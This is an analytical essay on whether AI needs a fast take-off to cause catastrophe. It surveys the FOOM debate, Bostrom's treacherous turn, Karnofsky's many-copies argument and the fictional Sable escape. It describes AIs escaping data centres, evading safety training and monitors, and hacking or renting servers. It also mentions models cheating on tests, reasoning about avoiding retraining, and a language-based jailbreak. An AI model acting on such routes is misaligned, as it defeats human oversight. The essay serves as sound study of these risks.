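# Does AI need a fast take-off to cause catastrophe? The case of critical infrastructure

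## What a fast take-off is, and the claim that catastrophe depends on it

An AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a fast take-off, this would take days to months, because AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Much of the early writing about the dangers of AI relied on a fast take-off, so a reader who finds the loop far-fetched may well conclude that the dangers are too.

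Critical infrastructure is a concrete test of that conclusion. It consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, transport, health care, finance and communications. Much of it depends on control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, and an intruder who gains access to them can do physical damage. Some writers think an AI system could do dramatic harm this way only after improving itself very rapidly. Others think gradual progress is enough, and still others think ordinary defences can cope.

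### From the intelligence explosion to FOOM

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that one would appear within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge's essay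 *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes. Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but leaves open how much better, and how long each round would take.

In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post titled *Hard Takeoff*. His slogan was "AI go FOOM", where FOOM imitates the sound of something going up in flames. Let y stand for the ability of an AI system. If an outside force of constant strength improves the system, as human programmers do, ability grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the system's own ability sets the pace, then dy/dt = my, and ability grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky compared the first case to a constant investment in a bond and the second to a bond whose returns the owner reinvests. With stronger feedback, ability can become infinite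 in a finite time. If dy/dt = e^y and y starts at zero, then y = −ln(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would literally follow that equation. He argued that a chain of such feedbacks should either peter out or explode, and that a gentle climb at a human pace would require exactly the right amount of diminishing returns. A reader objected under the post that m can take any value, so the exponential equation doesn't separate fast from slow. That seems right about the equation. Yudkowsky's argument depends on his judgement that the range of human-paced outcomes is narrow compared with all the others, and one can reject that judgement without making any mistake in the mathematics.

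The economist Robin Hanson did reject it. He and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. As Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case, a machine can rewrite its own code and people cannot, so it grows faster, and whatever grows faster wins in the end, possibly within days. Hanson estimated that taking over the world within a week would require capacity to grow by some twenty orders of magnitude, far outside any trend he knew of. In his experience of growth economics, dozens of factors speed each other up, yet total growth is usually still a steady exponential. His favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in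 1968, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few big ones from one laboratory.

Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect twenty orders of magnitude of growth in a week. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it could build things molecule by molecule, and more after that. He added that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years. That is longer than most definitions of a fast take-off allow, so even the best-known advocate of FOOM did not rest his case on a take-off of days or weeks. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still held that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk.

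### Speed, jumps, leads and final ability

"FOOM" has since come to cover several ideas at once. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes recalls the typical scenario as a small team with very little computing power whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months. The post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* includes the outcome in its definition, in which the AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours "and then" dismantles humanity. Under that definition, anyone who finds the timetable absurd may feel justified in dismissing the harm too. The term combines four separate things, and any one of them could happen without the others.

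Take-off speed is how quickly AI improves, and writers disagree about where fast begins. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts minutes, hours or days as fast. *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, gives days or even hours for a fast take-off and months or years for a slow one, while LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* reserves "soft" for years or decades. A six-month take-off is therefore slow by the textbook's definition but too quick to be soft by LessWrong's. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who later took over Hanson's side of the debate, measures take-off speed by economic growth instead. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano calls take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows a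 little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Even Christiano's slow take-off involves growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the present rate, and he still gave a fast take-off a chance of about one in three.

A discontinuity is a sudden gain in ability far larger than earlier trends predicted, whatever its cause. Gradual progress follows a trend without such jumps. Because the trend can be very steep, gradual progress can be fast, and slow progress can include a jump. The textbook's example of a discontinuity is nuclear weapons, which suddenly multiplied explosive power. Its example of gradual progress is computer processors, which improved enormously along a fairly predictable curve. Smooth progress can also have abrupt effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone reports a better benchmark score in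 a minor journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, the whole of society changes.

A third question is whether one project pulls ahead of all others. At the extreme, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve complete domination. Speed makes this easier, because the same head start produces a larger lead when progress is quick. If ability doubles every year, a project three months ahead is about 19% better than its nearest rival; if ability doubles every month, it is eight times as good. But a lead can also grow without a fast take-off. According to the textbook chapter, an organisation with far more computing power can use its better systems to attract investment and develop better training methods, until nobody can catch up.

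The speed of growth is also separate from the level at which it ends. Self-improvement might be rapid for a month and stall slightly above human ability, or it might take thirty years and end far higher. Yudkowsky expected physical limits to stop the process at some level, but one very far above the human brain. The final level may not matter much for infrastructure, since an attacker needs only enough ability to carry out the attack.

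### Three sizes of harm

The ability an AI needs depends on the kind of harm, and "AI could attack the power grid" may mean any of three very different events.

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, whether or not damage follows. For example, an AI system might get into a water utility's network and change a pump's setting, which the operators notice and correct the same afternoon. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, from which society can still recover. An attack might cut a large country's electricity for weeks in winter, so that heating, water treatment and hospitals fail one after another. Many people would die, and the survivors would rebuild the grid. In a takeover, AI systems permanently end human control over the future. They might run the power stations and the data centres those stations supply, and nobody could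 ever switch the AI systems off.

These three harms differ in kind as well as size. An intruder who can enter one utility may be unable to damage its equipment, and a blackout, however long, does not give anyone lasting control. Applying evidence about one size of harm to the next therefore requires a further argument.

In the original FOOM story, the smallest harm comes before the take-off. *Hard Takeoff* describes a hypothetical AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it has in mind will take fifty years. It studies the code of operating systems and routers, then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky remarked that this might not need anything humans would regard as genius, only low-grade reasoning about millions of bytes of machine code. The stolen computing power then triggers the fast take-off. A thought experiment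 from 2008 is not evidence about real systems, but the AI that carries out this internet-wide intrusion is one that Yudkowsky describes as practically flatlined.

### The claim as an argument

The view that catastrophe needs a fast take-off, or at least a sudden jump, has a respectable argument behind it. In three steps:

1. A given harm needs ability above some threshold.
2. Under gradual progress, defenders improve, rivals match the leader and warnings arrive before any AI system crosses that threshold.
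3. So only a sudden jump lets an AI system do the harm.

Premise 1 sets a threshold of ability, and a system that reaches it after ten years of steady progress can do what a system that reaches it in a week can do. The threshold also depends on more than intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) separates an agent's intelligence from its knowledge and from its control, meaning the actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow. An AI system that already has an operator's password needs less intelligence than one that has to find a way in. This complicates premise 1 without refuting it, and almost everyone in the debate could accept some version of the premise.

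The argument depends on premise 2, which is about speed. Suppose that attackers improve at a steady rate g and that defenders catch up with any given level of attack after a delay L. The attackers then stay ahead by g × L for as long as the growth lasts. A harm that needs a lead of a certain size becomes possible once g × L exceeds that size, even without a jump. A jump only adds to the lead until the defenders catch up. At ten units of progress a year, an operator who fixes weaknesses within a month lags by less than one unit, while an operator who leaves the same equipment alone for ten years lags by a hundred. The model is crude, since defence is not a single number and some defences also stop attacks that nobody has seen before. Even so, it shows that premise 2 requires defenders not only to improve but to do so with a short delay wherever a failure would be catastrophic.

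The same goes for rivals, with L as their delay behind the leader. The claim about warnings has its own difficulties. Alexander argues that a slow take-off would make the danger obvious before the situation became desperate, leaving time to test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board. Yudkowsky's answers, as Alexander reports them, do not depend on a jump in underlying ability. Regulators may hold back useful products, so that AI's abilities have little visible effect on the economy, and an AI with hostile aims may pretend to be less capable than it is. Even a warning shot, a visible but limited failure that shows a larger one is possible, helps only if somebody acts on it.

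### Necessary, sufficient, or a risk amplifier

According to step 3, a sudden jump is *necessary* for the harm, so a single route to the harm under gradual progress would refute the step. Hardly anyone believes that a jump is *sufficient*, meaning that the harm always follows from it. Good's explosion ends well if the machine is docile, and Yudkowsky's "desired case" was also a FOOM, by an AI with safe values. Luuk lists six conditions that together are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, and the arrival of a superintelligent agent is only the first. The agent must also have the critical knowledge or acquire it quickly, turn it quickly into control, become competent enough through this knowledge and control together to cause a catastrophe, and then misuse that competence. The list does not show that superintelligence is necessary, because Luuk allows for harm through existing know-how, or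 through access alone by an agent that understands very little.

A *risk amplifier* makes a harm more likely or worse without being necessary or sufficient for it. Rain makes car crashes more likely, for example, but most drives in the rain end safely and people also crash on dry roads. A fast take-off could amplify the risk of blackouts but be necessary for an AI takeover, so whether AI needs one to cause harm may depend on the size of the harm.

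The sections on data centres and on whether defenders keep pace test the first part of premise 2. The section on warnings tests whether warnings come in time and whether anyone heeds them. The claim that rivals match the leader matters most for takeover, and the section on harms that might still need a sudden jump tests it for that case.

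## The case that catastrophe needs a sudden jump

Hardly anyone has made the full argument that AI could do great harm only after a sudden jump in ability. Pieces of it appear in an analysis of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in Robin Hanson's objections to early work on AI risk, and in a critical review of a 2025 book that predicts human extinction. The pieces fit together fairly well, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

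### The jump in *Superintelligence*

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski examines how much of Bostrom's book depends on a jump. He did the work while at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. On his reading, Bostrom locates the danger in the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue its makers' aims. Bostrom then assumes that AI will improve through a sharp, discontinuous jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some equally permanent loss, is likely. Adamczewski thinks the conclusion depends on this assumption, because Bostrom uses the jump at several points in the argument.

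The most important argument is that an AI would need a decisive strategic advantage to seize control. Suppose ten laboratories build AI systems and each system improves a little every month. The best one will be somewhat ahead, but if it tries to seize control, it will face nine others that are nearly as able, as well as the people and governments that use them. To win, it must be stronger than all of them together, and a jump could give it that strength before anyone copies whatever caused it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies similar reasoning to states. It argues that if the United States built superintelligence a week before China did, American supremacy would not automatically follow, and China would probably keep its position as long as its systems stayed nearly as good. The outcome depends on the size of the gap,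 and an intelligence explosion is one way to open a large one.

Bostrom also relies on the jump to rule out trial and error. Engineers usually learn to make dangerous machines safe by building weaker ones, watching them fail and correcting the faults. That works only if the weaker machines exist and fail in ways similar to the stronger ones. After a jump there may be no intermediate systems to learn from.

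The same argument applies to what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI system with hostile aims behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. Under gradual progress, some earlier system would presumably try this too soon, or hide its aims badly, and its makers would notice. With a jump, the first system clever enough to form the plan may also be strong enough to carry it out.

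The argument about a lead depends much more on a sudden jump than the other two do. Gradual progress would give people chances to correct their mistakes, but they could still fail to fix a fault they saw early, and a company may keep selling a flawed system because it is obedient enough for now. By contrast, a single system would need a very large lead to defeat everyone else, though section 1 showed that a lead can also grow without a jump.

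Adamczewski found that several later writers no longer assumed a jump. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, still rely on the alignment problem. They argue that misaligned AI systems could spread through the economy until human values gradually lose their influence over the future. Their scenario depends on a gap in ability between AIs and people, not between the best AI and the next best, as Bostrom's does. Others don't rely on the alignment problem either, and worry that malicious people will misuse AI, that it will make war between great powers more likely, or that competition will wear away things people value. Adamczewski says that none of these dangers crucially relies on a jump, that they are rarely existential in scale, and that their proponents had worked them out in less detail than Bostrom had his.

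An attack on a power grid by people using an AI system would be misuse. On Adamczewski's account, misuse does not require a discontinuity, and calling it "rarely existential" does not rule out a great many deaths.

### Hanson's reasons to wait

In 2017 Hanson complained that AI risk had become something of an industry while almost nobody discussed how likely foom was. He thought even Bostrom basically assumed it. As far as Hanson could tell, foom was still the main reason for society at large to worry about AI now, so he concluded that anyone who thought it unlikely should also value work on AI risk less.

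Hanson argued that a believer in foom must think a single AI system, with a team that is tiny on a global scale, could within hours to months become more effective than the rest of the world put together, including rival AI teams. It would need this superiority in at least one crucial task, such as stealing resources or improving itself. It isn't enough to think that machines will become much smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that an economy full of smart machines will grow far faster than ours. Hanson suggested two ways foom might happen. The team might find a big innovation in the system's architecture that quickly led to several more, or the system might reach a size beyond which its ability grew disproportionately.

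For a world without such a local explosion, Hanson compared AI systems to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than individuals and, in his view, smarter, yet they remain largely under control. Owners try to keep control of their organisations because losing it costs them money and exposes them to lawsuits and retaliation. If an organisation harms others, its victims can sue it or stop dealing with it, its neighbours can shun it, and governments can act against it. None of this requires anyone to approve an organisation's every action or understand its motives in detail. Hanson saw no clear reason why these methods should stop working when the organisation contained an AI.

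Hanson added the question of timing when AI Impacts interviewed him in September 2019. If AI appeared suddenly, in one place and fully formed, people could influence it only beforehand, and since nobody would know the date, they would have to start at once. Hanson accepted that reasoning as "perfectly plausible" given the scenario. He objected to the scenario itself, and based his objection on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big pieces.

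Hanson supposes that human-level AI is on average two hundred years away. If it depends on one insight that could come at any time, the chance that it arrives next year is one in two hundred, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on a great many small advances, the lucky and unlucky ones average out, and Hanson expects it to take perhaps 10% more or less time than the average. A standard model gives the same figure. If the work consists of n independent steps with exponentially distributed lengths and the same mean, the standard deviation of the total is 1/√n of its mean, so a hundred steps produce a spread of 10%. An arrival within the next ten years would then be nine or ten standard deviations early, which in practice means it won't happen.

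Hanson's evidence for small steps comes from outside AI as well as inside it. In every academic field, including mathematics, citations follow about the same distribution, and the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with a few modest jumps. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, looked like a leap when people plotted playing strength against time, but Hanson recalled an analysis that plotted strength against computing power and found AlphaGo on trend. He said he would change his mind if a better architecture could improve a system by a factor of ten or a hundred, because one team could then suddenly leave the others far behind. A 10% improvement would hardly affect when AI arrives or how suddenly.

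Hanson's argument that AI will progress in small steps is better than his forecast of when it will reach human level. Three years before the release of ChatGPT, he put human-level AI at least a century away, relying on experienced researchers who said they weren't close. A narrow spread around the average arrival date is reassuring only to someone who knows the average. Hanson conceded in the interview that for a person with no idea how much work remains, the arrival would still be more or less random. Small steps make it unlikely that one team will leap past everyone else, but they don't show that the whole field is far from a dangerous level.

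Hanson's other reason to wait is that most problems appear on a small scale first. Car crashes are frequent, local and fairly small, so people could wait for real crashes before working out how to deal with them. He gave the example of someone in the year 1000 assigned to solve nuclear war or social media addiction, who would not know enough to do anything useful. Hanson accepted that engineers plan for accidents that have never happened. Before a nuclear plant opens, they consider every possible failure, and every pair of failures, and change the design accordingly. But they need a design to work from, and Hanson doubted that anyone could do the same for an AI system nobody had yet described. He also feared that warning too early would use up the public's patience, as he thinks fifty years of announcements about space colonies have done.

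None of this commits Hanson to slow change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by one of his critics, quotes a later post in which he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries that would last roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months. If growth accelerated at a steady rate over that decade, the take-off would count as slow by Christiano's definition, though most people living through it would probably not call it slow. He does reject the idea that one small project could bring about such growth alone while everyone else stood still.

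Hanson does not seem to have made foom a main subject again. In another later post, quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he likens fears about AI to fears of admitting too many immigrants or of letting the young question tradition. By August 2026, the biography on his academic homepage briefly mentioned AI risk among his recent subjects, along with falling fertility and the cultural drift he blames for it.

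### Collier's review and her correction

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, says she takes the danger seriously but reviewed the book unfavourably. Her review, *More Was Possible*, calls the intelligence explosion "essential" to the story that MIRI has told since the 2000s. In that story, an AI's values change beyond recognition while it improves itself, so the good behaviour of an early version is no evidence of how the final one will behave.

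Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares still needed the idea of a fast take-off but had stopped defending it. By her count, it gets two sentences in their book's introduction, yet it plays a major role in the fictional takeover at the centre of the book and is "hammered home" in the chapters on why every current plan will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt at a safe superintelligence. Collier thinks this follows only if today's systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach researchers anything. She saw little sign of such a break, because progress, though fast, had followed fairly predictable scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but by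 2025 it had already spent years there.

Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review by saying that his arguments did not depend on a fast take-off. Clara Collier disagreed, but she partly conceded after a rebuttal by the AI safety researcher Max Harms. In an online reply, she explained that her drafts had tried to distinguish FOOM, intelligence explosion, fast take-off and radical discontinuity, but that she had settled on "the most extreme formulation", which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still thought that the book's scenario makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI (an AI about as generally able as a person) and earlier systems. Recursive self-improvement or a new training method could cause such a discontinuity.

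The commenters under her reply argued about whether the book's story contains such a break. In the story, a company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable decides that it wants new skills, finds that it can alter itself to acquire them, and plans how to get around the training meant to stop it escaping. One commenter thought that only the degree was new, since recent real models had already rewritten tests to cheat at coding. Another pointed out that the book itself mentions models that were thinking in 2024 about how to avoid retraining. The same commenter compared the three technical advances behind Sable with the changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and found the plot somewhat, but not absurdly, more abrupt than reality would probably be. Collier replied that a model that comes up with such an idea when asked is very different from one that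 acts on it unprompted during training. No earlier model in the story could rewrite itself to become smarter.

A further comment concerned safeguards. Sable becomes more capable at the same time as it starts to think in concepts its monitors can't follow, but the commenter pointed out that an update could have made its reasoning unreadable to them without making it any more capable. The book gives a real example of such a failure. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting round the training by asking in Portuguese. A safeguard can therefore fail abruptly while ability rises smoothly, which weakens Collier's claim that the argument needs a break between one generation of AI and the next. But this doesn't establish Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that every safeguard anyone now plans will fail, because, as Collier says, whether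 a particular safeguard holds against a particular system depends on the details of both.

### Near-certainty, takeover and catastrophe

Collier's corrected claim is therefore about certainty. She calls the case for doom "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, and she would accept a book that argued for an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. Some of the book's admirers are also less certain than its title suggests. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agrees with the main thesis after adding a "probably" before "dies". Self-improvement is not always central to the argument, even among people who expect the worst. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger from superintelligence, says that a feedback loop of self-improvement "can" arise, and lists it alongside the speed and memory of digital systems.

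Liron Shapira, who has debated Hanson about the end of humanity, considers doom much more likely than foom. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), he gave doom a probability of 50% and foom 10%. Even if foom always ended in doom, it would account for only 10 of those 50 percentage points. The other 40 must come from the 90% of futures without foom, which implies that the chance of doom in those futures is at least 44%. If he thought doom required foom, he could not put doom above 10%. This depends on how narrowly Shapira uses the word "foom". If foom has to happen within days, the other 90% would include jumps that take months.

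Bostrom and Hanson both think that a single AI system needs an enormous and sudden lead to conquer the world. But Hanson expects something like a peaceful takeover in the long run. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually rule the earth and will probably not be very similar to us. He regards this as an extreme case of what happens to every generation, which ages and loses control of the world to successors with different values. He doubts that anyone can stop it, or that stopping it is obviously worth the effort. Christiano and Grace also foresee a gradual loss of control, but they regard it as a danger to prevent. Hanson's doubts about foom therefore don't mean that he expects humans to stay in charge.

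Nobody in this group argues that AI needs a sudden jump to cause a catastrophe from which society could recover. Hanson comes closest, because his comparison with organisations might seem to cover every kind of harm. But he admits that the ordinary methods of control sometimes fail, and his examples include wars and revolutions. Wars have killed millions of people without any jump in intelligence. He offers reassurance only that no organisation has so far destroyed the world, and a nationwide blackout falls far short of that.

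The incentives Hanson relies on also weaken as the harm grows. If a company worth 50 billion dollars causes 500 billion dollars of damage, its owners can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so fear of liability won't make them as careful as they should be. The incentives disappear when whoever controls the AI system wants to cause the damage. Hanson's argument is about owners who lose control by accident, and he simply assumes that the same laws and customs would restrain an attacker.

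Hanson's advice to wait for concrete problems doesn't justify waiting here either. Power stations and water works already exist, so engineers can examine what might fail in them, one component or pair of components at a time, as they do for a nuclear plant, without knowing how a future AI will work. In the 2019 interview, Hanson said people should already be working on computer security and automated tools against hackers. He added that security experts' warnings are "roughly right" but that most firms ignore them because other business seems more urgent. A utility that behaves like those firms may fall years behind its attackers, and section 1 showed that such a delay can create a large lead without any jump.

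## The case that catastrophe does not need one

AI might cause catastrophe without a fast take-off in several ways. An AI system that can hardly improve itself might escape and take over, or systems no cleverer than people might win because there are so many of them. Harm might also build up from many smaller disruptions, or come from attackers who improve faster than defenders year after year. Each of these arguments replaces the fast take-off with another assumption, which may be no easier to believe.

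### Which premises depend on speed

Max Harms, whose rebuttal led Collier to correct part of her review, is an alignment researcher at MIRI, Soares's institute. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025; IABIED is short for the book's title), he agrees that MIRI has long talked about a rapid intelligence explosion, and he thinks one is at least somewhat likely. But he denies that the book's argument needs one, and he checks this against a list of the book's main points that Peter Wildeford compiled for another review.

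According to that list, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence is possible and will arrive eventually, since machines did not stop at the human level in chess or Go. They argue that engineers grow AI minds through training without understanding them, and so cannot control the values that result. In their view, training for general competence gives an AI goals of its own, and nearly any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and remove whoever might switch it off. They also hold that humanity has only one chance to get a superintelligence's values right. They conclude that extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds such a system, and they call for a worldwide halt.

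Harms finds that the claims about arrival, values, goals and power do not depend on speed, and none of them specifies a rate of progress. A system that took forty years to reach superintelligence could still have goals that nobody chose. He suspects that Collier needs a fast take-off only for the claim about a single chance, which is covered in the section on warnings.

However, speed still matters to the claim about values. Engineers cannot control an AI's values today, but the conclusion follows only if they still cannot when superintelligence arrives, and slower progress gives them longer to learn. Harms raises this objection and answers that AI minds would still be alien and opaque. He imagines Yudkowsky replying that the problem is so hard that even a smooth decade of progress would not be enough. That may be right, but it is a judgement about how hard alignment will be. In the discussion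 under his essay, Harms accepted that the book does not show that death is certain, because nobody can easily know how good alignment science will be when someone first builds a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about speed in the online supplement to their book. They write that their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. They think thresholds matter because they leave less time to respond. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and about two days to cover the rest, so anyone who waited until the halfway point to pay attention would have had very little time left.

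### Sable, an AI that puts off improving itself

The takeover story in the book follows an AI with limited powers of self-improvement. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares chose such an AI to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion.

Sable is the model from section 2 that Galvanic leaves thinking overnight about a large set of mathematical problems, after adopting a new training method that scales better. Sable gets past its safety training and breaks out of the company's data centre. It considers making itself far more intelligent but decides that it can't yet, because it doesn't know how to make the result keep its present goals, a problem Galvanic's engineers also had with Sable. With roughly the intelligence it already has, it develops drugs and viruses, a pandemic strikes in several waves, and people lose control of the world. Sable doesn't undergo anything like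 an intelligence explosion or build molecular machines until after that. Collier was therefore wrong to give the explosion a major role in the takeover.

She had a better case when she pointed to the new skills Sable gives itself on that first night. That night of learning may be a jump in ability, but it isn't FOOM, a loop in which AI systems produce better AI researchers, who produce better ones again.

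Like Collier, Scott Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a fast take-off. In a passage that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes, he describes it as a single AI that "wakes up" and goes from harmless to frightening too fast for people to react. Collier also objects to their contrast between an AI's "deep" capabilities and the "shallow" tricks that contain it. She reads this as a claim that no constraint will hold past some level of intelligence, and she thinks that calling the constraints shallow assumes the conclusion.

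One commenter who disagreed with her pointed out that any story of continuous progress must include a first successful escape, which seems right. If AI systems get slightly better at escaping every month and the safeguards stay the same, one will eventually get out, and the escape will look like a sudden break even though progress was gradual. But the safeguards would probably not stay the same. If Sable's abilities had arrived over three generations of models, Galvanic might have caught the earlier ones trying to escape, and other companies would have had systems nearly as good that they could use to look for Sable.

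AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, had already considered what a takeover would look like in that case. He saw no strong reason to be confident that an AI would find seizing power harder than starting an intelligence explosion, so it might become able to seize power first. AI systems were poor at programming other AI systems in 2017 but have since become much better at it, which makes that order look less likely than it did. He also anticipated Sable's reason for waiting, which is that an AI without an explicit description of its own preferences may be unable to build a smarter one that shares them. But he thought an AI that skipped the explosion would surpass people by a smaller margin, so its takeover attempt would be more likely to fail and containment would be more useful against it. On this view, an intelligence explosion increases the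 risk of takeover but isn't necessary for it.

The pandemic is another difficulty for the story. Collier doubts that raw intelligence is the limiting factor in most of the tasks in a takeover. The biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could engineer organisms in this way without many experiments, which would take a long time to set up. The objection is stronger against a limited AI than against a vast superintelligence, because a less able system would presumably need more experiments and so run more risk of being discovered. AI in Context's comparison of the Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its own video version raises a smaller difficulty. The book gives Sable several abilities that the most powerful models lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words, though models could plausibly gain them within a few years. Sable's story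 shows that a takeover without FOOM is coherent, but fiction cannot show how likely one is.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, does not require an AI more intelligent than people. He assumes AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. He then asks whether many such systems could win if they coordinated to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", setting aside why they would.

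Karnofsky's answer depends on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He takes his figures from researcher Ajeya Cotra's report on estimating the computing power needed to train and run a transformative AI system. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, which is roughly 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year each.

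That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. The total depends heavily on the cost of running a copy, which Karnofsky set at a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training run, the total falls to about 30 million, still more than ten times the US armed forces. He notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would raise the number of copies but push the date later than his figure of around 2036.

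The 300 million copies could earn money, rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky says this research could lead to a feedback loop and explosive growth in their numbers. The later stages of his story would then resemble a take-off, but the copies could reach the first few hundred million without the loop. Rapid technological change may not need a loop either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. They expect this even if AI does not improve its own software, computing power stops growing, and algorithms improve more slowly.

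Under gradual progress, the arrival of 300 million workers would not be a sudden jump, because the previous model would have been almost as able and its owners could have run it in similar numbers. People would therefore have had some experience of huge numbers of slightly less capable workers before the first fully human-level ones arrived.

Karnofsky agrees that switching off the computers would make things harder for the AI systems, because most of their servers may sit in a few places that people could shut down or attack. The AIs would need property of their own where they could run servers safely. He suggests that they might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting it for them, or exploit security holes in a company's servers so that they seemed to be working for the company while using its machines for themselves. He argues that keeping the number of AIs low would not remove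 the danger, because a single escaped system could copy itself onto any computers it managed to hack or rent. He acknowledges that all this is speculative, and it requires the AIs to remain undetected for a long time.

Section 2 imagined ten laboratories with similar systems, where the leader needs a very large advantage because it has to defeat the other nine. Karnofsky replies that the balance of power does not help if the ten systems cooperate against people. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs and humans, and no system would need a lead over the others. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a similar idea from the book, in which thousands of superhuman AIs around the world wait until a joint attack would succeed.

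This argument assumes coordination between AI systems instead of speed, and neither Karnofsky nor the story of Sable establishes that the systems would coordinate. Collier asked why all the copies of Sable would stay perfectly aligned with one another throughout the takeover. Copies of one model at least share the same training, so they seem more likely to have the same goals than systems from rival companies. If many of the systems that people use for defence stayed loyal, Karnofsky's comparison of numbers would be very different.

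A smaller harm would not require this worldwide alliance. Karnofsky assumes only that each copy has the skill of a capable person at a computer. On the instructions of a single person or group, enough copies could try to do to thousands of utilities at once whatever a skilled human team could do to one over the internet. The section on attacks discusses how much such a team could do.

### Harm that builds up

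In one kind of scenario, companies put AI systems everywhere because it is profitable. A few systems cause trouble, but not enough to make the world stop using them, and their numbers and influence grow. Karnofsky's version ends in a conflict, and he refers readers to Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* for a more detailed account of a scenario of this kind. In the scenario that Adamczewski attributes to Christiano and Katja Grace, human values gradually lose their influence over the future, without any need for a conflict.

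One commenter under Harms's essay thought such a gradual transfer of control much less dangerous than FOOM, because if no single system ever takes over, no single release has to be perfect, and engineers can correct each version's faults in the next. Another replied that people may lose the ability to turn back long before AI systems are in charge. He gave the stock market as an example. He thought not much of its value had depended on AI investment five years earlier, but now people on the same page were arguing against stopping AI development because the market would probably crash. One of them had estimated that more than 10% of the S&P 500's value depends on AI.

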